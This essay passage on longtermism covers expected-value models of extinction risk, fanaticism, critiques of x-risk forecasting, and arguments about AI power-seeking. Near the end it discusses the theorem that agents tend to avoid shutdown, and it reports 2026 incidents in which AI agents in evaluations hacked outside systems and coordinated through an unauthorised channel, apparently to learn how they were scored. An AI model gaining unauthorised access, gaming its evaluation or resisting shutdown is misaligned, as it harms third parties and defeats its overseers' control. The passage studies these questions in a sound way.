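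Some predictable differences do last. If you bury a corrosion-proof object deep underground, you can be fairly sure that it will still be there in a million years, but it will make no difference to anyone. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, asks whether we can make differences that are both lasting and important, and builds a model to find out. He compares two uses of $1 million. Spent on vitamin A supplements, it saves about 333 lives at $3,000 each. He counts each life saved as 30 years of healthy life, so the benefit is 10,000 healthy years. The alternative is to spend the money on reducing the chance that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. Its expected value depends mainly on these quantities:

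- *p*, the amount by which the money raises the probability of survival. Tarsney uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in a thousand years, and he supposes that all of that work together could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point.
- *r*, the chance in any year of an event that wipes out the difference the money made, such as a later extinction.
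- *s*, the speed at which people settle other star systems, which he puts at a tenth of the speed of light.
- The value of each settled star system per year.

In his "cubic growth" model, humanity spreads in all directions, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. Reducing extinction risk is then better than vitamin A if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3 percent a century. Many people who worry about extinction think the risk is far higher. Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century is equivalent to about 0.0018 a year, and the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of one in two is equivalent to about 0.0069. If such rates continued forever, vitamin A would be the better choice.

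But nobody knows what *r* will be, and this uncertainty favours longtermism. Because of the cubic growth, dividing *r* by ten multiplies the expected payoff by roughly 10,000. If there is a 99 percent chance that *r* is far above the threshold and a 1 percent chance that it is a tenth of the threshold, the expected payoff is around a hundred times that of vitamin A, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent chance.

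Tarsney also has a "steady state" model, in which humanity never settles other stars. With ten billion people on Earth, each enjoying one healthy year per year, his value of *p* yields 0.0002 healthy years annually. The benefit would have to last 50 million years on average to match vitamin A supplements. But the result is extremely sensitive to *p*. Todd has estimated that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by a full percentage point, which implies a *p* of 10⁻⁷ per million dollars, five million times Tarsney's figure. At that rate, ten years of survival would match the supplements, and the comparison would hardly depend on the far future. Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously.

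He concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if we simply maximise expected value and don't mind acting on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. If we do mind, the case depends on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious. He deliberately chose most of his assumptions to be unfavourable to longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains that he kept *r* constant partly for that reason and partly for simplicity.

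His model covers only efforts to put the world into a better state that persists, and other writers question how common such opportunities are. Thorstad (2021) argues in *The scope of longtermism* that longtermism holds in a narrower class of decisions than its supporters suppose. *On the prospects of longtermism* adds that good things are usually harder to keep than bad ones. For example, a death is irreversible, but a flourishing community lasts only as long as people maintain it. Extinction needs no upkeep, so it is a better candidate for a lasting difference than most improvements are.

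### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $100 gift to AI safety has a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting a catastrophe, so its expected value is high only because the future at stake is so large. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a certain, moderate good if the outcome is good enough. Most people find this view absurd. It would seem to require you to give your wallet to a stranger who promised to use magic to create a trillion trillion happy lives, and who raised the number whenever you said you didn't believe him.

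Giving up a safe benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one is hard to avoid. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. That seems a good trade. He keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 percent of its current value. After 50,000 trades, she holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of about 2 in 10²², and she dies that night.

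Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value such gambles must have one of three unwelcome features. On a reckless theory, every trade is an improvement, so it is better to give up a sure thing for almost no chance of a vast one. On a timid theory, at some point a very slightly higher risk of getting nothing is not worth taking, however much larger the prize becomes. The third option is to hold that each trade is an improvement but that the last ticket is not better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

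Wilkinson defends the reckless answer in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), partly with the same kind of sequence and partly by pointing to other implications of timid theories. The obvious timid theory puts a ceiling on value, so that each additional happy life counts for less as the total approaches it. But then the worth of a gamble depends on how much value the universe already contains. A donor choosing between bednets and a long shot might need to find out how happy people were in the ancient Indus Valley, although nothing she does can affect them. Wilkinson finds this harder to accept than fanaticism. Many readers will not, but they should explain which unwelcome implication they would accept instead.

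Longtermists can also deny that their probabilities are so small. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for AI imply that $1 billion of careful spending would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Governments and drivers take precautions against smaller risks than that. It would be odd to approve of the $1 billion programme but dismiss each of the ten million $100 gifts that could pay for it.

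This reply depends on how accurately we can estimate what the money achieves. On Tarsney's cautious value of *p*, $1 billion raises the chance of survival by only 2 in 100 billion, and the worry about fanaticism applies to the whole programme. The objection is therefore strongest against projects with little evidence that they work, and much weaker against one that would noticeably reduce a large risk.

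### Risk that never goes away

Thorstad's objection needs no unusual view about probability or value. He grants expected-value reasoning and totalism and asks what follows if extinction risk is as high as many longtermists believe. He starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century of human life has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − *r*, through two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum

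*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The whole future is worth only 4*v* if the risk is 20 percent a century, but 999*v* if it is 0.1 percent.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything that follows, for a total of *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on the level of risk.

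If the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. If humanity survives, the expected value is that of five centuries, including this one, so the gain is 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. If the risk is 2 percent, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but the expected future is ten times as long, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain no more than *v*.

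If ten billion people live in each century, a gain of 0.1*v* amounts to a billion lives, which is large but far from astronomical. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. In the model, at a background risk of 20 percent, that is worth 500,000 lives, or 0.05 lives for each $100. AI spending then does only twice as much good as bednets, compared with 4,000 times as much on their smallest population estimate. At a background risk of 2 percent, the same $1 billion would be worth ten times more. Believing that the world is very dangerous therefore weakens the case for spending on extinction risk, which is the reverse of what most people expect. Thorstad develops this point further in a later paper, *High risk, low reward*.

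Thorstad tries several ways to restore the astronomical value. Later centuries may be better than this one. If value grows in proportion to time, the gain becomes *fv*/*r*, and at 20 percent risk a 10 percent cut is worth 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5*v*. Quadratic growth produces huge numbers when risk is low (about 50,000*v* at 0.2 percent a century), but that doesn't help someone who thinks risk is high. Supposing that our actions reduce risk in every future century doesn't help much either. Starting from 20 percent, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth about 0.56*v*, and a permanent cut of nine tenths is worth 45*v*.

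The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. Suppose risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later century. The safe future that begins next century is worth 9,999*v*. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk raises our chance of reaching it by two percentage points, so the gain is about 200*v*, or 2,000 times as much as before.

The table gives the value of the same cut if the perilous period lasts longer or the later risk is higher. The single-century column follows from Thorstad's formula, and the other figures are his.

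| Risk per century afterwards | 1 century of peril | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

Someone who believes both that existential risk is high and that reducing it matters astronomically more than other good causes has to assume the "time of perils" hypothesis, under which the danger passes within a few centuries and then stays very low. If the risk stayed at 0.01 percent a century, humanity's expected future would be about a million years.

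### Reasons to expect a time of perils

People who think risk is high usually blame new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, which suggests that risk will rise. If they expect risk to fall steeply and permanently instead, they need some reason to think humanity will learn to control what it invents.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who named the time of perils, thought the danger arose because our power had outgrown our wisdom. Ord agrees and hopes that humanity will mature, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad answers that neither Sagan nor Ord explains how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. If humanity acted as one, he argues, it would have 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5 percent of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as China or India. Extinction would then matter about 20 times as much to a united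 humanity as to the smaller country, far short of the change that is needed. The calculation seems incomplete, because a united world would also have no arms races, which may cause much of the risk. But it is fair to ask why anyone should expect such unity soon.

Thorstad thinks the best argument is probably an economic one that Leopold Aschenbrenner offered in 2020. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a sensible society will move workers and research from consumption to safety. Some economists expect pollution to rise and then fall for this reason. Aschenbrenner proved that, under a range of assumptions, existential risk would also rise and then fall, eventually towards zero.

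Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model, risk comes from consumption. That fits climate change, but the dangers that most worry longtermists, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology itself. Safety research may also create new dangers, as with asteroid deflection. And the proof assumes that society divides its resources in the best way. But safety from extinction benefits the whole world, so each country would rather let the others pay for it, and longtermists themselves complain that the world neglects the problem.

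Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 for the coming century. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settling planets many light years away might give real protection, but reaching them would take millennia, and by then the perilous period would have lasted too long.

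The most important argument for people who work on AI is that AI itself would end the danger. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, for example by detecting a dangerous pathogen early or stopping a war before it began. Ord attributes most of this century's risk to AI, so on this view the main source of the danger could also end it. If so, making the first superintelligence safe would be worth something close to the 200*v* in the table.

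Thorstad's 2022 paper sets this argument aside in a footnote because one paper has no room for the questions it raises. He takes up part of it in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, where he doubts that AI systems would improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed humans. He argues that good ideas become harder to find and that bottlenecks slow growth. Evidence on how fast AI progresses bears directly on this factual dispute. Even if he is wrong, the argument requires more than a superintelligence that obeys its makers. Rival states might each have one, and risk would then depend on relations between them. A single state that used one to remove every threat could also become the permanent tyranny that longtermists fear.

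None of this shows that a time of perils is impossible, and longtermists need it to have only a modest probability. Chappell makes this point in his reply to Thorstad, and Greaves and MacAskill's practice of averaging over scenarios leads to the same conclusion. If you give a 1 percent chance to the version worth 200*v* and a 99 percent chance to risk staying at 20 percent forever, the first contributes 2*v* to the expected value and the second only about 0.1*v*. You would have to put the chance of a time of perils below about 1 in 2,000 before the persistent-risk scenario contributed more.

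A sceptic may well assign the hypothesis a probability that low. It requires risk to fall by a factor of 2,000 and stay there for a million years, and few things in nature or history behave like that. A tiny probability might be reasonable if there were no specific argument for the hypothesis, but the argument from AI is specific, and giving the hypothesis less than one chance in 2,000 seems overconfident. Thorstad's model therefore shows that much of the value of reducing extinction risk comes from a hypothesis longtermists have seldom defended in detail. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines that hypothesis as part of a series on whether maximising expected value puts existential risk ahead of everything else.

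### Errors in the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that common calculations overstate the benefits of reducing existential risk, apart from any question about a time of perils.

One mistake is to confuse the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in a given period. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth over the next billion years. The figure is right if the reduction raises the chance of surviving the whole billion years by that amount. To have even that small a chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average risk below about two in a million per century. Making only this century slightly safer is therefore worth much less than Bostrom's figure.

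Another mistake is to ignore background risk. Preventing an engineered pandemic doesn't secure the entire future, since a war or an AI catastrophe might follow a century later. The figure of 10¹⁴ future lives amounts to 10,000 centuries with ten billion people in each. If all the other dangers together carry a 20 percent risk per century, humanity can expect four more centuries after this one if it escapes the pandemic, rather than 10,000.

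The last mistake is to assume, as many estimates do, that there will be about as many people as Earth or the galaxy can support. Birth rates are below replacement level in much of the world. In their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears consider what would happen if they stayed that low. If each generation were only 80 percent as large as the one before, all future generations together would be just four times the size of the present one. Nobody knows whether birth rates will stay low for centuries, and a longtermist can answer that even a small chance of a huge population raises the expected number of future people. But that answer relies on the unlikely scenarios that make people worry about fanaticism.

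Other chapters of the volume show how longtermists can respond without winning every point about extinction. Ord treats humanity's history as a curve and distinguishes ways we might change it, such as raising its level or making it last longer. In the simple model, raising its level can matter more. If risk is 0.1 percent a century, a lasting 1 percent improvement in every later century is worth about 10*v*, while eliminating this century's risk is worth only *v*. But the improvement would have to persist, so Tarsney's question applies here too.

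Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in their chapter that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of people now alive. Thorstad accepts that his models do little to challenge spending that can be justified this way.

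## The charge that longtermism is unscientific

Critics who call longtermism unscientific make several complaints. Some say that nobody could ever test its claims. Others say that researchers who study existential risk use poor methods, or that their probabilities of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to use. A reader can accept any one of these complaints and reject the rest. For example, a researcher may use careful methods to study a claim that nobody can test. A danger may also be real even if estimates of its probability are unreliable.

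### Whether anyone can test longtermist claims

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. Masrani applied Popper's ideas to the early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. In the draft, a donor called Shivani has $10,000 to give. Spending it on malaria prevention would save about three lives. Spending it on lowering the risk of a repressive world government would do as much good as saving 100 lives, and spending it on AI safety would do as much good as saving 100,000 lives.

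The figure of 100 comes from multiplying four guesses by Shivani's share of a $1 billion programme:

- There is a 1 percent chance of a world government within a century.
- The programme would improve the average life under that government by 0.1 percent.
- There is a 0.1 percent chance that the improvement would last until civilisation ends.
- A quadrillion people (10¹⁵) will live in the future.

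Researchers have measured malaria deaths and the effect of bednets, but nobody has measured any of these four numbers. Masrani objects that the two calculations look alike, although only the malaria one contains knowledge about the world. Since no data constrain the guesses, a longtermist can always pick numbers that favour the cause she prefers. If she assumes ten trillion future people instead of a quadrillion, the estimate of 100 lives falls to one, and malaria prevention wins. A rival could also invent a class of "super x-risks" with even larger stakes and use the same reasoning to take money away from work on existential risk. Masrani concludes that nothing could refute an argument of this kind.

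Ben Chugg develops the complaint in *Strong longtermism, irrefutability, and moral progress*. If one person believes that AI safety work will cut existential risk by 5 percent and another believes the figure is 10⁻¹⁹ percent, Chugg sees no way to decide between them. He also worries that people learn which policies work by watching the results and correcting their mistakes, but someone who acts for the sake of people a thousand years away will never see the results. They also may not foresee what those people will need, just as nobody before the Industrial Revolution could have foreseen the need for an eight-hour working day.

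Masrani also argues that the "probability" of extinction has no meaning, because there are infinitely many possible futures and no correct way to order them. He compares them to an endless row of balls, with the black ones standing for futures in which humanity dies out. If white and black balls alternate, half of them seem to be black. If the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones follow each white one, two thirds seem to be black. He also borrows an argument from Popper that the course of history depends on what people will discover, which nobody can know in advance. A person living in 1200 could not have given the invention of the internet even a low probability, because she could not have had the idea.

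The argument about infinity would also rule out weather forecasting. Tomorrow's weather can turn out in infinitely many ways, yet forecasters sort the possibilities into rain and no rain, give each a probability and check how often they were right. We can likewise sort futures into those where people are alive in 2100 and those where they aren't. The argument about future knowledge is better, and it gives good reason to distrust any detailed picture of life in a million years. But it has less force against worries about extinction, because the person in 1200 who could not foresee the internet could still have known that nobody would invent anything if everyone died.

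Falsifiability is also an odd test for an ethical view. No observation could refute the claim that future people matter as much as we do, or Masrani's own view that we should favour the present. The factual claims in the longtermist argument vary widely in how well they can be checked. Astronomers can count large asteroids and engineers can measure what an AI system does, but nobody can check how many people will live over the next billion years. The argument can also fail by its own calculations, as it does for asteroid and pandemic spending on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population estimate. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, objects that Masrani treats some tentative examples as logically necessary consequences of the moral view. Longtermists can reject all of Shivani's numbers and conclude only that they don't yet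 know how to help the far future.

Masrani is right, though, that longtermists can choose their numbers freely. If changing a guess by a factor of 100 reverses a conclusion, and nobody can say which guess is better, that conclusion should not be the only basis for spending much money.

Longtermists answer that decisions can't always wait for data. No government can run a trial of nuclear war, and a government that spends nothing on preventing it is in effect treating the risk as negligible. In the comments on Chugg's post, a user called Linch argues that people who refuse to give numbers still act on unstated intuitions, which are even harder to check. We can decide how much to trust different people's forecasts by how well they have done on other questions. Linch concedes that this check becomes somewhat meaningless for very small probabilities, possibly for anything below one in a thousand.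 Chugg replies that numbers about the unknowable give a false sense of security, and that we should expect mistakes and build institutions that can correct them.

That is good advice for mistakes that people survive, but nobody would be left to correct an extinction. Chugg wants to keep working against nuclear war and pandemics because these problems exist now and don't depend on assumptions about the number of future people. Yet to decide how much to spend on preventing such disasters, he would still have to judge how likely they are, and he couldn't learn that from a randomised trial.

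### How researchers study existential risk

Cremer and Kemp criticised the field from inside it in *Democratising Risk* (2021), when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They published a later version as a book chapter in 2024. They think the study of global catastrophe is vital, but that its most influential approach, which they trace to Bostrom, is not yet adequate. By May 2021 other authors had cited Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers on existential risk a total of 1,046 times, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24 citations.

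Cremer and Kemp begin with definitions. An existential risk threatens humanity's "potential", and people disagree about what that is. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. This definition puts a world whose people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress in the same category as a world emptied by nuclear war. Ord leaves "potential" open, hoping that humanity will first make itself safe and then work out what its potential is in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell whether our potential is safe until we know what it is. The usual definitions also don't specify how much potential must be lost, or how likely the loss must be to last forever. Two researchers with the same evidence may therefore classify a risk differently because they have different values.

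This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure existential risk as a single quantity. Journalists often report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, although it covers every kind of existential catastrophe. The problem is much smaller for extinction alone, because people with almost any values can agree on whether anyone is left alive. Cremer and Kemp accept this and recommend that scientists study the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethical question of which futures are good.

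They also complain that the field ignores the science of disasters. Most books on existential risk list a few hazards, such as asteroids, engineered viruses and AI, and consider whether each could destroy humanity. Disaster researchers and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change treat the hazard as only one part of a risk, along with who and what is exposed to it, how easily it can harm them, and what damage people may do in responding to it. A list of supervolcanoes would leave out a moderate eruption near vital infrastructure, which might also cause a global catastrophe.

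Cremer and Kemp give the example of spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, which seems to pose no direct global threat. But if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had masked would arrive within a few years, on top of the war. They therefore think it is naive to ask whether climate change "is" an existential risk, and would instead ask how much it raises the overall chance of extinction. They warn that a field that looks for a single hazard able to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction", and that it will favour dangers such as AI, where a lack of data leaves more room for a complete story.

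This criticism is a reason to change research methods but not to worry less, because better methods would not necessarily produce lower estimates of risk. If hazards combine, assessing them one by one may understate the danger, and this applies to AI as much as to climate change. An AI system that could never kill everyone by itself might still help someone make a pathogen or push rival states towards war.

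Cremer and Kemp also object that the researchers are too much alike. Most work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and analytic moral philosophers dominate the highest levels of the field. Even without pressure from donors, people with similar backgrounds may share the same blind spots. Cremer and Kemp cite theoretical work and simulations by Hong and Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a more uniform group whose members are individually better. These simplified models can't be used to estimate how much error the field's uniformity causes, but Cremer and Kemp give a plausible example of such an error. They say many researchers pay little attention to bans and moratoriums because they assume somebody will eventually build any powerful technology. Yet a 1976 treaty against military weather modification seems to have curtailed research on it.

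*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, First Monday, 2024) examines how such assumptions spread. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a community decides what counts as knowledge. The paper traces the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, three ideas that brought several communities together. It then describes four ways in which the community develops and spreads those ideas: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to the paper, these practices reinforce one another.

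Their study helps explain how a belief could become common without much outside testing. It cannot show that the belief is false, since every field recruits students, holds meetings and rewards work its members admire. The important question is whether outsiders check the results. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

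Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how much checking is done in alignment research, the technical work of making sure that very capable AI systems have acceptable aims. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Four reported how their methods performed in the worst case or under attack, and nine discussed their limitations seriously. One person classified all the papers, and with so small a sample the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. The pilot also had no comparison group, so it does not show that alignment research is checked less than other AI research.

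Weak checking is a bigger problem in AI safety than in most fields, because researchers have to show that something will not happen. An image classifier that is right 99.9 percent of the time is excellent, but an AI system that behaves well in 99.9 percent of tests may still fail disastrously in the rest. Navaie points out that nobody can ethically test a system until it fails if the failure might destroy civilisation. A capable system might also behave well only during tests. Navaie's remedy, which is close to Popper's, is to treat each claim that a system is safe as a conjecture and let other people try hard to refute it.

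### Where the probabilities come from

Ord's estimates have very different kinds of support. He based his estimate for natural risks on humanity's survival so far. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, so the natural risk of extinction is unlikely to be much more than 1 in 2,000 per century. There is no such record for AI, so Ord started from surveys in which AI researchers gave roughly even odds that machines would outperform humans at almost every task within a century. He then judged that, if this happened, there was about a one in five chance that humanity would lose control of its future. Multiplying the two probabilities gives his estimate for AI, which is one in ten. He warned in *The Precipice* that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

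Cremer and Kemp doubt that surveying machine-learning researchers can establish whether AI is an existential risk. Someone who builds AI systems has no special knowledge of how societies will cope with them decades later. Ord also took only half of his calculation from the surveys, since the one-in-five figure was his own judgement.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, set out his reasoning more fully in a 2021 report. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

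| Step | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
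| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Dividing the problem into steps lets critics identify which one they reject, but the answer is still imprecise. If every figure were ten percentage points lower, the product would be under 2 percent. If the first five were each ten points higher and the last were 100 percent, it would be about 13 percent.

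In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a prize competition run by the FTX-financed grant-maker Future Fund, Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty is this large. If a catastrophe needs three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, the average risk is 12.5 percent, but the risk is below 1 percent in half of the eight combinations. Bates puts the best estimate for an AI catastrophe at about 1.6 percent and thinks the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. A distribution of possible risks describes the uncertainty better than a single number does. However, someone who decides by expected value has to use the average, and a small chance that the risk is very high may be a good reason to take precautions.

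The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term political and economic questions, made forecasts about threats to humanity. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and finally joined mixed teams. The organisers paid for good arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say, because the right answers for 2100 would come too late to reward. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the median estimates in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

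| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the world's population below 5,000. These definitions avoid the vagueness that Cremer and Kemp complained about. But months of discussion and payments for persuasion hardly narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, and the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI remained about eight times the superforecasters'.

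By 2025 the institute could check some of the short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so that July. Across the short-term questions, neither group was clearly more accurate, and the people who had forecast well did not hold noticeably different views about extinction from the rest. The results give reason to distrust confident claims that AI will progress slowly. They do not show whether 3 percent or 0.38 percent is closer to the truth, because someone who correctly predicts the speed of AI progress can still be wrong about whether it will cause extinction.

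The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability is usually justified by past cases or by theory. Car insurers have records of millions of similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no accepted theory, so only personal judgement remains. Their subtitle says that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification".

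Good forecasting records can't solve this problem, because skill at judging rare events is very hard to measure. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unlikely events, and another gives 0.1 percent. The chance that none of the events will happen is 37 percent if the first is right and 90 percent if the second is. So even after 100 questions, we often couldn't tell which forecaster was right, and one who overstated rare dangers tenfold might keep an excellent reputation. Researchers also make avoidable errors. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a review by Beard, Rowe and Fox, found that people in the field often cite figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist.

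Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, defends the forecasts in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that explicit probabilities let the public see who has predicted AI progress well, and that they can complement scenarios and other tools. Her argument is persuasive for questions whose answers we will know within a few years, but less so for extinction by 2100.

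Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. But if nobody can estimate the risk, as they argue, nobody can be confident that it is tiny or that restrictions on AI would make it worse. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent amounts to an expected 30 million deaths in a population of eight billion, not counting future generations. Such an estimate may be good enough to justify precautions, but it can't support the fine comparisons of lives saved per $100 that longtermists have drawn from such figures.

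### Whether the charge still fits AI

Several of these critics wrote when dangerous AI agents were still imaginary. Some writers still treat the whole subject as speculation. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that nobody can now verify promises about AI able to do any intellectual task, because they concern a distant, undefined future. That may be true of claims that AI will transform civilisation, but claims about how agents behave are easier to verify because researchers can now observe them.

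One of those claims is that AI agents will seek power. The usual reasoning starts from "instrumental convergence", the idea that a few things, such as money, resources and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad argues that this idea supports much less than people think. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that many AI agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control.

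Thorstad grants that training can give an agent goals its designers did not intend. Designers sometimes reward the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. An agent may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. An agent that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But these were simple systems, and Thorstad thinks that language models understand instructions much better. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

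He also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They define an agent's power in a state *s* as

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the present state, and *V*\* is the total reward that the best plan would earn from there. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. Power in this sense is an agent's average ability to get what it wants in future. Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options gives an agent at least as much power for most ways of assigning rewards to states.

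Suppose, for example, that a patient agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and choose one of four other states to remain in forever. If the five states have five different rewards, shutdown has the highest reward in only a fifth of the possible orderings, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four fifths. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would tend to avoid shutdown, and they conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

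Thorstad objects that an agent can want to stay on without wanting to rule anyone. An agent whose only aim is to save whales, for example, also does better with more options. He then imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each state, it does something like counting sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would choose Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to remove. If we reply that a clever agent would see that all those states are really alike, we admit that we can predict little about what it will do by counting states.

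We also can't infer from the number of possible goals which ones training will produce. Thorstad could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady instead of helping her across the road, but having many ways to harm her does not make him more likely to do so. He concludes that the leading arguments do not establish a catastrophic drive for power, and that policymakers and longtermists who rely on them need better ones.

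This is a convincing criticism of the theorem but a weaker reassurance about AI, partly because a model's answer to a question is poor evidence of what it will do during a long task. More direct evidence came a month later, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack and coordinated through an unauthorised channel. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

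According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. This is what instrumental convergence predicts on a small scale, when agents gain unauthorized access because it is useful for another goal. The prediction could have failed. If capable agents had always stayed within their limits, Thorstad's optimism about language models would look much better supported. But the evaluations had given these agents hacking tasks, so the incidents do not show how often agents with ordinary tasks would do the same. They also do not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake, or that they could have kept it once people noticed and tried to stop them.

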